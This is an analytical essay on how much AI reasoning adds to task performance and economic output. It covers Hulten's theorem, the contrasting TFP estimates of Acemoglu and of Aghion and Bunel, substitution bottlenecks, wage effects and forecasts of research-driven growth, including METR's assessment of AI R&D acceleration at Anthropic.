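To turn on-and-off results into a share of tasks, an analyst needs to know how each task came out in both modes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) provides this for a test in which a model judges other models' answers. On answers that involved reasoning, the results were:

| | Right with reasoning off | Wrong with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with reasoning on** | 79.85% | 16.58% |
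| **Wrong with reasoning on** | 1.72% | 1.86% |

With reasoning on, the model judged 96.43 per cent of cases correctly. It judged 79.85 per cent correctly in both modes and 16.58 per cent only with reasoning, so about 17 per cent of its successes depended on reasoning (16.58 / 96.43). But for ordinary chat, it judged 93 per cent of cases correctly in both modes.

Average scores can hide how much reasoning matters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared answers given with and without step-by-step reasoning to questions about what one person believes about another's beliefs. On the most complex questions, the model solved 58 in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. Reasoning raised the total by ten, from 97 to 107, but it changed whether the model was right on 88 questions.

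Some of those differences must be luck, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical settings. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in their test to this inconsistency. An experimenter should therefore run the model with reasoning two times and compare those runs with each other, as well as with direct answers. If the two reasoning runs disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, a similar rate of disagreement between reasoning and direct answers is no evidence that reasoning matters.

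Even a careful measurement of how much reasoning helps applies only to the model tested. On single attempts at Kelly and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83.8 per cent with high reasoning and 55.0 per cent without reasoning, a relative loss of 34 per cent. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, the relative loss was 6 per cent. Both models answered the same questions, so the difference in loss comes from the models.

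The share need not shrink with every new model, however. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 100 tasks. It does 50 acceptably with or without reasoning, does 20 only with reasoning, and fails 30, so reasoning accounts for 20 of its 70 successes, or 29 per cent. Its successor does 65 with or without reasoning, does 25 only with reasoning, and fails ten, so reasoning accounts for 25 of its 90 successes, or 28 per cent. The share barely changes, even though the new model can do 15 more tasks without reasoning and can use reasoning to do some tasks that the old model failed. It's therefore better to report all three counts, along with the model, its settings and the standard the work had to meet.

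## Turning a share of tasks into a share of economic value

If AI can do 70 of an insurer's 100 tasks, it can't necessarily do 70 per cent of the work by value. The tasks take different amounts of time, the people who do them earn different wages, and AI saves more on some than on others. Economists therefore weight tasks by hours or wages, remove those that would cost more to automate than automation would save, and multiply the weight of each remaining task by the saving on it. They may also have to allow for tasks that depend on one another, which can affect the estimate more than all the other adjustments.

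### Weighting tasks by hours or wages

Weighting tasks by hours prevents a two-minute task from counting as much as a two-day one, and weighting those hours by wages gives better-paid work more weight. In the claims office with two specialists and eight other handlers, deliberation took 56 of 400 weekly hours, or 14 per cent. Suppose the specialists earn £30 an hour and the others £15. The insurer then spends £1,440 of its £7,200 weekly wage bill on deliberation, or 20 per cent.

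Wages are a reasonable measure of value where employers compete for workers, because an employer will pay about as much for an extra hour of work as that hour adds to revenue. But they measure only the value of one more hour, not the total value of all the hours worked. The insurer may value the last hour of a specialist's week at £30, yet lose a very large sum if nobody examined disputed collisions at all.

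### Tasks that are not worth automating

AI may be able to do a task but cost more than the worker's time. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that at current costs, American firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 per cent of computer vision tasks, which involve interpreting images.

Fixed costs can make the same task worth automating in one firm but not in another. For example, a hypothetical garage chain could spend £60,000 a year on cameras and software that save its ten inspectors 5 per cent of their time. If each inspector costs £35,000 a year, the system saves only £17,500. A chain with 50 inspectors would save £87,500, which is more than the system costs.

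The 23 per cent figure also applies to only one point in time. Svanberg and colleagues modelled what would happen if the cost of AI fell by 10, 20 or 50 per cent a year. Aghion and Bunel conclude from these scenarios that about half of vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if costs halved every year.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga call it a "category error" to apply the 23 per cent to purely digital tasks, because software that only reads and writes text needs no cameras. Suppose an insurer pays 5p for a model to read a customer's letter, which saves a handler three minutes, worth £1. The insurer gains from the first letter, and would still gain if step-by-step reasoning raised the fee tenfold, to 50p.

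Even at a low fee, some digital tasks aren't worth automating. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga accept that AI's output may be too poor, that it may not fit the way a firm works, or that a task may arise too rarely to justify the setup. Checking the output can also use up most of the saving, as in the GDPval calculation, where reviewing GPT-5's work left a professional only slightly faster.

### Hulten's theorem

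The usual way to add up the savings is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by about the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by the task's share of GDP. The effects of several tasks add up:

growth in TFP ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + …

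Here *s* is a task's share of GDP and *c* is the proportion by which its cost falls.

The same reasoning works for a single firm. If an insurer spends 10 per cent of its budget on letters and AI makes them 20 per cent cheaper, that frees 2 per cent of the budget, which pays for about 2 per cent more of everything the insurer does. An analyst doesn't need to know how letters interact with other tasks, because a well-run firm has already divided its budget so that an extra pound is worth about the same wherever the firm spends it. This approximation is good only for small savings.

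### Two estimates from one formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to estimate the effect of AI over ten years. He took the GDP share of exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues and the share worth automating from Svanberg and colleagues. For the saving in labour costs, he averaged the results of Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. He also multiplied by labour's share of the value that exposed tasks produce, since AI would save workers' time but not the cost of buildings or machines. With the inputs listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the calculation is

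0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

TFP would therefore rise by 0.66 per cent in ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's draft gave 0.71 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 57 per cent produces the higher figure.

Acemoglu thought that even this estimate might be too high, because the early trials used tasks that are easy to learn. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of whether it succeeded. Allowing for these tasks lowered his estimate by a fifth, to about 0.53 per cent. The estimate would fall by that much if, for example, a quarter of the tasks were hard to learn and AI saved only a fifth as much on them as on the others.

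A task can be hard to learn without requiring deliberation. A claims handler may decide at a glance to phone an angry customer and never find out whether an email would have worked better. The discount is still relevant to reasoning models because developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check. However, a profession can make its work easier to check. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of software engineers, who spent decades building automatic tests for their code.

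Aghion and Bunel used the same formula but got 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows how Acemoglu's estimate would have changed if he had used only one of their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's estimate with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
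| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits inputs that are multiplied together, exposure accounts for almost half of the tenfold gap and the share of tasks worth automating accounts for another third. The exposure figure is the weakest part of the larger estimate. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rated abilities instead of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that a similar share would apply to GDP. Their estimate that 50 per cent of exposed tasks are worth automating is easier to defend, since AI will probably get cheaper over ten years and most office tasks need no special hardware.

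The difference in cost savings comes mainly from a trial in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 55.8 per cent. Acemoglu left it out because its task was too narrowly defined, while Aghion and Bunel included it. They also treat a rise in productivity as an equal percentage fall in labour costs, which can overstate the saving. Handlers who settle 25 per cent more claims an hour reduce the labour cost of each claim by only 20 per cent (1 − 1/1.25).

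Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which studies supply the inputs. Newer estimates vary just as widely. According to the MIT Stone Center, Korinek and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the gain by 2030 would be 0.7 per cent in their modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in their substantial scenario and 13.4 per cent in their extreme scenario.

All the trials behind the 2024 estimates came before reasoning models, and the exposure ratings Acemoglu used were for a text-only model from early 2023. His estimate of 0.66 per cent therefore fits pattern completion, with people supplying any reasoning, better than it fits the AI of 2026.

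The formula also leaves out some ways AI could raise output. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for dismissing two of them without good evidence. AI could improve work that machines already do, such as searching the web, and it could create new tasks for people, as computers created programming.

### When tasks depend on one another

*AI Economics* (2026) points out that a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast still needs client meetings, reviews and court dates. If these steps limit how many cases the lawyer can finish, they are weak links, and even instant drafting can't remove the limit.

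Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from one task could make total output unlimited. If σ is between 0 and 1, every task remains essential, but firms and customers can partly replace one task with another. For example, if advice by video became almost free, car owners might do more small repairs themselves instead of visiting a garage.

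Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They base this on estimates, between 0.3 and 0.7, of how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which they treat as an upper limit on σ. They also point to spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other tasks, that share would probably have risen.

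Deciding what to do can be a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also notes that desktop computers have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive.

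Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while the labour and capital in all other tasks stayed where they were. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. If all the cognitive work that AI might do accounted for a third of GDP, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

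Over longer periods, however, machines keep improving after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. This supports the criticism that counting only a one-off saving leaves out later gains, but the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's account of when machines took over each task. If machines took over tasks at half the rate this account implies, the minimum difference would drop to 0.1 percentage points a year.

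### How far faster desk work could raise output

We can calculate a ceiling on how much automating office work could raise output from the labour-time shares in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. Suppose that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, workers can move freely between them, labour is the only input, and AI reduces the time needed for procedural and simpler desk work to zero. That work now takes 16.8 of every 100 hours. The economy could then produce the same output in 83.2 hours, so in 100 hours it could produce 100 / 83.2, or about 1.2, times as much.

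If AI also did all the contextual judgement at a desk, the accelerated share would be 44.7 per cent and output could rise 1.8 times. Adding expert desk work and discovery brings the share to 48.9 per cent and the ceiling to 1.96. The general formula is

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 / (1 − σ)),

where *s* is now the share of hours. The exponent is larger than in the previous formula because workers can move to the tasks that still need them. The table shows the effect of easier substitution.

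| Desk work that takes no time | Share of hours | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural and simpler | 16.8% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 2.09 |
| Contextual judgement as well | 44.7% | 1.81 | 2.33 | 3.27 | 10.7 |
| Expert work and discovery as well | 48.9% | 1.96 | 2.61 | 3.83 | 14.7 |

The same shares of hours are compatible with output doubling or rising almost fifteenfold. But the choice of σ matters this much only when tasks come to take almost no time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked their raters what it would take for AI to halve the time a task takes. If AI halved the time for the 44.7 per cent, output would rise 1.29 times with fixed proportions and only 1.34 times with σ at 0.75. An analyst forecasting modest time savings can therefore worry less about σ and more about whether the savings are real.

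The gain also depends on whether workers can change jobs. If office staff couldn't move into physical work and the economy needed desk and physical work in fixed proportions, making desk work instant would not raise output at all. With σ at 0.3, it would multiply output by 1.33 if office staff had to stay in desk work and by 2.61 if they could move. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the gain would take years to reach the higher figure.

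Once desk work takes no time, physical work sets the ceiling, so better reasoning at a desk can't raise it. Expert desk work and discovery add little to the ceiling because they take up only about 4 per cent of hours. Work that requires people to move around or observe their surroundings, but not to handle objects, takes up 14.8 per cent. If AI and robots made this work instant too, the fixed-proportions ceiling would rise from 1.96 to 2.75.

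These ceilings combine pattern completion and reasoning. To separate the two, an analyst has to estimate how much of the contextual judgement AI could do without written steps. Suppose it could do half, and that direct answers or ordinary software could handle all the procedural desk work. The accelerated share would then be 16.8 + 0.5 × 27.9, or about 31 per cent of hours, and the ceiling would be 1.44. Using reasoning for the rest of the desk work would raise the ceiling to 1.96, adding as much as 36 per cent to output. The half is only an assumption, and how much people rely on recognition in this work is a poor guide to how much AI could do without written steps.

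Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga object to using one value of σ for the whole economy, because AI can replace human labour more easily in software engineering than in construction. Part of this objection is about how well AI does a given task, which Jones and Tonetti represent separately from σ. But the general point is sound, because some goods and services are easier to do without than others. For example, a family might accept a video call in place of a visit to an accountant, but a call could not replace a new roof.

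### Work that other people reuse

Hours are a poor measure of value for work whose results many people can reuse. A newly discovered method can save time in millions of tasks, but discovery takes up only about 0.1 per cent of American working time, so an analyst who weights it by hours would conclude that automating it hardly matters.

Suppose an analyst at an insurer spends 40 hours working out a better way to detect staged collisions, which saves each of the firm's 1,000 handlers ten minutes a week. The method saves about 8,700 hours in its first year, more than 200 times the hours she spent on it. If other insurers copy it, they benefit without paying her, so her wages don't reflect its full value either.

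This is a strong objection to treating 1.96 as a limit on what better reasoning could achieve. The limit holds only if physical work stays as slow as before, but a discovery made at a desk might lead to a building method that takes half the time, which would raise the limit.

Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out the production of ideas. But discovery has bottlenecks too. In their example, an AI system proposes new materials, perhaps millions of them, which scientists still have to test in experiments. Most deliberate work also produces results with little use beyond the case at hand. Finding out which driver caused a collision, for example, settles only that claim. An analyst should therefore give extra weight to tasks whose results can be widely reused, but not to every task that takes careful thought. Estimating how much automated research could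 speed up growth requires a forecast.

### Pay for the tasks that remain

Weighting tasks by current wages assumes that wages will stay the same after AI takes over part of a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that they will rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes over. If a machine takes over a job's easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay can rise. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, which tends to lower pay and increase employment.

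Their main example compares two kinds of office clerk over about 40 years. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the difficult tracking and pricing calculations, leaving mostly counting and stocking shelves. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their employment grew by 175 per cent.

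Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in task descriptions, assuming that tasks described in rare, specialised words require more expertise. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent. Part of such a rise may come from less expert workers leaving, which increases average pay even if nobody who stays gets a raise.

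This effect can distort an estimate of how much value depends on deliberation. Suppose ten insurance claims handlers earn £30,000 each and spend a fifth of their time on disputed collisions. At their wages, that work is worth £60,000 a year. AI then takes over everything else, and the insurer keeps two handlers for the disputes. If it has to pay £42,000 each for people with the necessary skill, the same work costs £84,000. An analyst who relied on the old wages would have predicted a saving of £240,000 instead of £216,000, and would have undervalued the deliberative work by about 29%.

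Workers may also do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can take more care over strategy. If AI did 90 per cent of a lawyer's work and the lawyer spent the whole week on the remaining 10 per cent, the fixed-proportions formula would give ten times the output. But clients may not want ten times as much legal work, even at a lower price, and firms would then employ fewer lawyers.

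These pay effects don't neatly follow the division between pattern completion and reasoning, because experts can work without deliberating, as radiologists' first impressions show. Autor and Thompson also note that proofreading is an easy task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. Still, AI that can reason is more likely than earlier systems to take over the hardest part of an office job. If it worked out who caused each collision and the handler only had to explain the decision to the customer, the insurer could hire from a wider pool and might pay less, as happened with inventory clerks.

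## Forecasting large economic effects before general reasoning

If AI halved the time needed for most American desk work, output would rise by roughly 30 per cent and then level off. Forecasters who expect a transformative impact mean a larger change, on the scale of the industrial revolution, usually expressed as growth that stays at several times its normal rate. Whether AI could cause such a change before it is capable of general reasoning depends largely on which work it would have to take over.

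| Argument | Inputs that decide the result | Where the reasoning share enters |
|---|---|---|
| Many limited systems add up | Tasks within reach, time saved on each, adoption | It limits the tasks within reach |
| The last tasks decide | How complexity varies across tasks, speed of automation, investment | It affects how many hard tasks remain |
| Research is enough | Share of research automated, how fast new ideas get harder to find, experiments | It limits how much research AI can take over |

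### Many limited systems

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how AI could become broadly capable without any single system being able to do everything. He imagines a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, including building new services. An insurer might use one program to read photographs, another to check policy wording and a third to draft letters, and have a fourth built when a new kind of claim appears.

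In this model, coordinating the services requires the most reasoning. Someone has to split the junction claim into parts and notice when the photographs contradict a driver's statement. Drexler expects services to do much of that too, and some of them could reason very well within their own field. He therefore argues that AI can do without generality, but he doesn't claim that it can do without reasoning. He also describes how AI could be organised, but doesn't estimate how much work can be divided up in this way.

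*The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes three levels of "transformative" AI. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most of society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would compare with the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of limited systems could plausibly reach the lowest level in insurance by settling most claims, yet have little effect on national growth. Economists' growth models mostly concern the highest level.

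### Whether short training tasks are enough

Broad automation would come sooner if developers could train AI for long jobs by using tasks that last only seconds. Ajeya Cotra made this question precise in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, where "TAI" stands for transformative AI. She defined a model's effective horizon length as the amount of its work that developers must observe, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In simplified form,

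training computation ≈ computation per second of work × effective horizon length × number of examples.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its effective horizon is about a second. Running a claims department might require a horizon of months, because the losses from a bad policy change would appear only later. If the number of examples stayed the same, lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour would multiply the training computation by 3,600, and lengthening it to a 40-hour week would multiply it by 144,000.

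The effective horizon can be much shorter than the time a task takes. If developers can score each step of a disputed claim separately, they can tell whether the model has improved without waiting for the settlement. A model may also learn general skills from short tasks and need only a little training on long ones. Deliberate work often has a long effective horizon because a mistake in one step may not show until the end, but some of it, such as a ten-second sum, has a short one.

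METR's time horizon describes what a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's describes what it takes to train one. By early 2026 METR's 50 per cent time horizon had reached about 12 hours, although leading models learn largely from predicting words and from problems with checkable answers. This gives some support to the view that training on short tasks can teach models much of what they need for long ones. The evidence is limited because developers also train models on longer tasks when a program can score the result.

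### Whether the hardest tasks run out

Even if AI took over most work, the remaining tasks could hold back growth. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens as machines take over those tasks too. They divide work into tasks much smaller than O*NET's and order them by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially. The outcome depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper bound.

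If the complexity of the tasks people can do has no bound, they always have some work left. In the "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages grow by about 2 per cent a year. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose, faster automation raises wage growth until machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages collapse because too many workers compete for too few tasks, even though some human tasks always remain.

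If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, machines will eventually be able to do all of them. Korinek and Suh assume this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another, following a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In their model, wages collapse before machines can do every task, after about three years in the faster scenario. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year.

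That 18 per cent comes from assumptions about machines and savers, and AI's abilities affect only when it begins. Once machines can do everything, growth in the model is

(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18.

Here *A* is yearly output per unit of capital, *ρ* is people's impatience to consume, *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out, and *η* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If *A* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 per cent. Investment matters just as much before that point. From the model's starting values, automating every task without adding capital would raise output by only 31 per cent.

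A fourth scenario comes closest to describing AI that lacks general reasoning. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover around the ninth year, after investment has made workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh suggest that law or culture might preserve such a tail, but a need for general reasoning would also preserve it.

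An analyst can't put the share of deliberate human work directly into this model, because the model defines a task's complexity as the computation a machine needs to do it. As in Moravec's paradox, that corresponds poorly to human effort. Reasoning mode creates a rough link between the two, since an AI system that writes out steps uses more computation on each answer. Some deliberate tasks would then be expensive for AI rather than impossible, and would become practical as computing got cheaper.

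### Which tasks hold back growth

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that much of the work left to people may not hold back growth. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential to growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). He classes energy production, infrastructure and science as bottlenecks, and hospitality, customer support, design and even academic research as supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes over every bottleneck task, but people may keep many supplementary ones because the computing power needed to automate them is worth more elsewhere.

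On this view, a forecaster needs to know how much of the work in bottleneck tasks requires reasoning, rather than how much of all work does. A barrister's closing speech could require a lot of thought without slowing the economy, while a simple job at a power station could slow it. Sorting the tasks is difficult. Restrepo counts academic research as supplementary but advancing science as a bottleneck, and many laboratories do both.

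Restrepo also disagrees with Korinek and Suh about pay. Restrepo calculates that average wages end up higher than before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because workers could always go back to producing as they used to. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also depend on ordinary capital, which automation can draw away from them. In both models, wages depend on what it would cost a machine to do the same work, so pay stops rising in step with the economy. Restrepo finds that labour's share of income eventually approaches zero.

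Checking AI's output could itself be a bottleneck. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time. Output that is too expensive to check may look valuable without being so. They add that automating junior work removes the practice through which people learn to check, and that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks. The paper doesn't measure these costs, but its theory fits the GDPval calculation in which review used up most of the time that GPT-5 saved. If people must reason through AI's answers to check them, the share of work that needs reasoning limits growth even when pattern completion produces every answer.

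Firms also have to fit tasks together. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, the economist Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish AI's competence at individual tasks from AI agents' ability to coordinate within a firm. Improvement at tasks such as writing and coding would gradually change wages, prices and who does what, while industries kept roughly the same structure. Once coordination passed a critical level, employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

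The two thresholds imply that Drexler's collection of services needs coordination before it can replace a department. They also suggest that slow change so far is weak evidence about what comes next. But not all coordination requires deliberate reasoning. Passing a file to the right colleague may be procedural, although working out why two departments have reached opposite conclusions usually takes thought.

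### Automating research

AI might have large economic effects before it takes over ordinary work. Holden Karnofsky argued in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century* that automating science and technology would be enough. He called this PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which could consist of several systems. For most of history, he argued, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas supported more people. This feedback loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children. AI researchers that a company can copy would restore it.

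*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a faster feedback loop within AI development. Better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which produces still better AI. Earlier technologies had such loops, but they didn't cause runaway growth. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. A loop accelerates only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs.

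Korinek and Suh derive a condition of this kind for the whole economy. Let Γ be the automated share of research tasks and Φ the automated share of production tasks. A third number, θ, describes how existing knowledge affects discovery. If θ is 0, the same effort always adds the same amount to productivity. If θ is −2, the same effort adds only a quarter as much once productivity has doubled. Growth then accelerates without limit if

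Γ > (1 − Φ)(1 − θ).

Their starting value for Φ is about 0.61, meaning that machines already do 61 per cent of production tasks. If θ is 0, automating 39 per cent of research is enough. If θ is −2, the required share is 0.39 × 3, or 117 per cent, so even complete automation of research would not be enough unless machines also did more than two thirds of production tasks.

The reasoning share enters the condition twice, because Γ stays low if AI can't do the deliberate part of research, and Φ stays low if it can't do the deliberate part of production. A forecaster who is confident about the reasoning share but not about θ still has a very uncertain forecast. The condition also assumes that tasks can replace one another fairly easily (σ = 1), so it leaves out weak links.

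Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse a feedback loop between research fields, in which progress in one can speed up others, as when better software helps chip design. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. This means that output in the model heads towards infinity by a finite date, so something outside the model would have to intervene. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if task automation advances fast enough.

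The 5 per cent figure is striking because pattern completion might well be enough to reach it. Fully automating software research is a much stronger assumption, because AI would have to choose research directions, interpret surprising results and drop ideas that aren't working. That comes close to general reasoning within one field. The forecast shows that AI needn't reason well about everything, but it gives little support to the idea that AI needn't reason at all.

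Physical work also limits the gains from automating research. EconoTimes reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) and co-authors. If AI did all research work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If research tasks are needed in fixed proportions, those multiples would imply that physical work makes up about 7 per cent of research in computer science and statistics and 25 to 33 per cent in chemistry and biology. Wide adoption of existing AI could double output in some fields.

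### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett base their case on American growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to private and public research combined. Capital investment accounted for around half of the growth, and the other sources included better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. The largest gains should therefore come from automating the work employers already spend the most on.

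The historical share is a fair guide to the value of slightly more research, but a poor one to the value of having thousands of times as many researchers. Erdil and Barnett accept that technology that fully automated research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim the same technology would be worth more in ordinary jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a compatible result from theory. Fully automating production would by itself greatly raise growth, because machines could build more machines, while automating research alone might not.

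Erdil and Barnett also dispute that science is mostly reasoning. They judged that only six of 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone, which they take to include writing and coding. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The rest involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They conclude that by the time AI can do a whole research job, it will already have taken over many ordinary jobs.

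Those labels are the two men's own guesses, and medical scientists aren't typical of the researchers who matter most to this debate, AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. Still, the example shows a gap in forecasts that treat a high reasoning score as a sign that science is about to speed up, because a system that reasons very well about a disease might still have to wait six months for the results of a mouse experiment.

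Computing power for experiments could limit AI research. Erdil and Barnett think a self-sustaining explosion in software would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. If progress also needs experiments, the outcome depends on how easily research effort can replace computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two inputs matter equally at the start and the supply of computing power is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.7, the figure Erdil and Barnett cite for labour and capital in American manufacturing, unlimited research effort would speed up progress only about fivefold. With an elasticity of 1, the possible speedup would have no limit. They know of no good estimate for AI research, so a large part of the argument remains unresolved.

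Another essay from Epoch AI questions whether doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, as growth models usually assume. The assumption may fail for millions of AI researchers, because extra researchers help only if they can work on separate problems at the same time and then combine their results. The essay still concludes that a technological explosion is probable, but that the usual evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

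### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether the research loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

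Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are.

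METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tests consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could be slower.

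A doubling of AI progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and more training computation. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

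Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, because experiments hold researchers back so strongly. With computing power for experiments fixed, each further doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress would take at least four times as much labour again. Her extrapolation doesn't address whether AI would improve fast enough to supply that labour.

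The systems that assist Anthropic's researchers can reason step by step, so none of this is evidence about pattern completion. The acceleration of AI research does count against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that ordinary jobs would be automated first, since the best agents still fail more than five sixths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. However, their prediction was about full automation, and a researcher who becomes ten times as productive with AI has not been fully automated.

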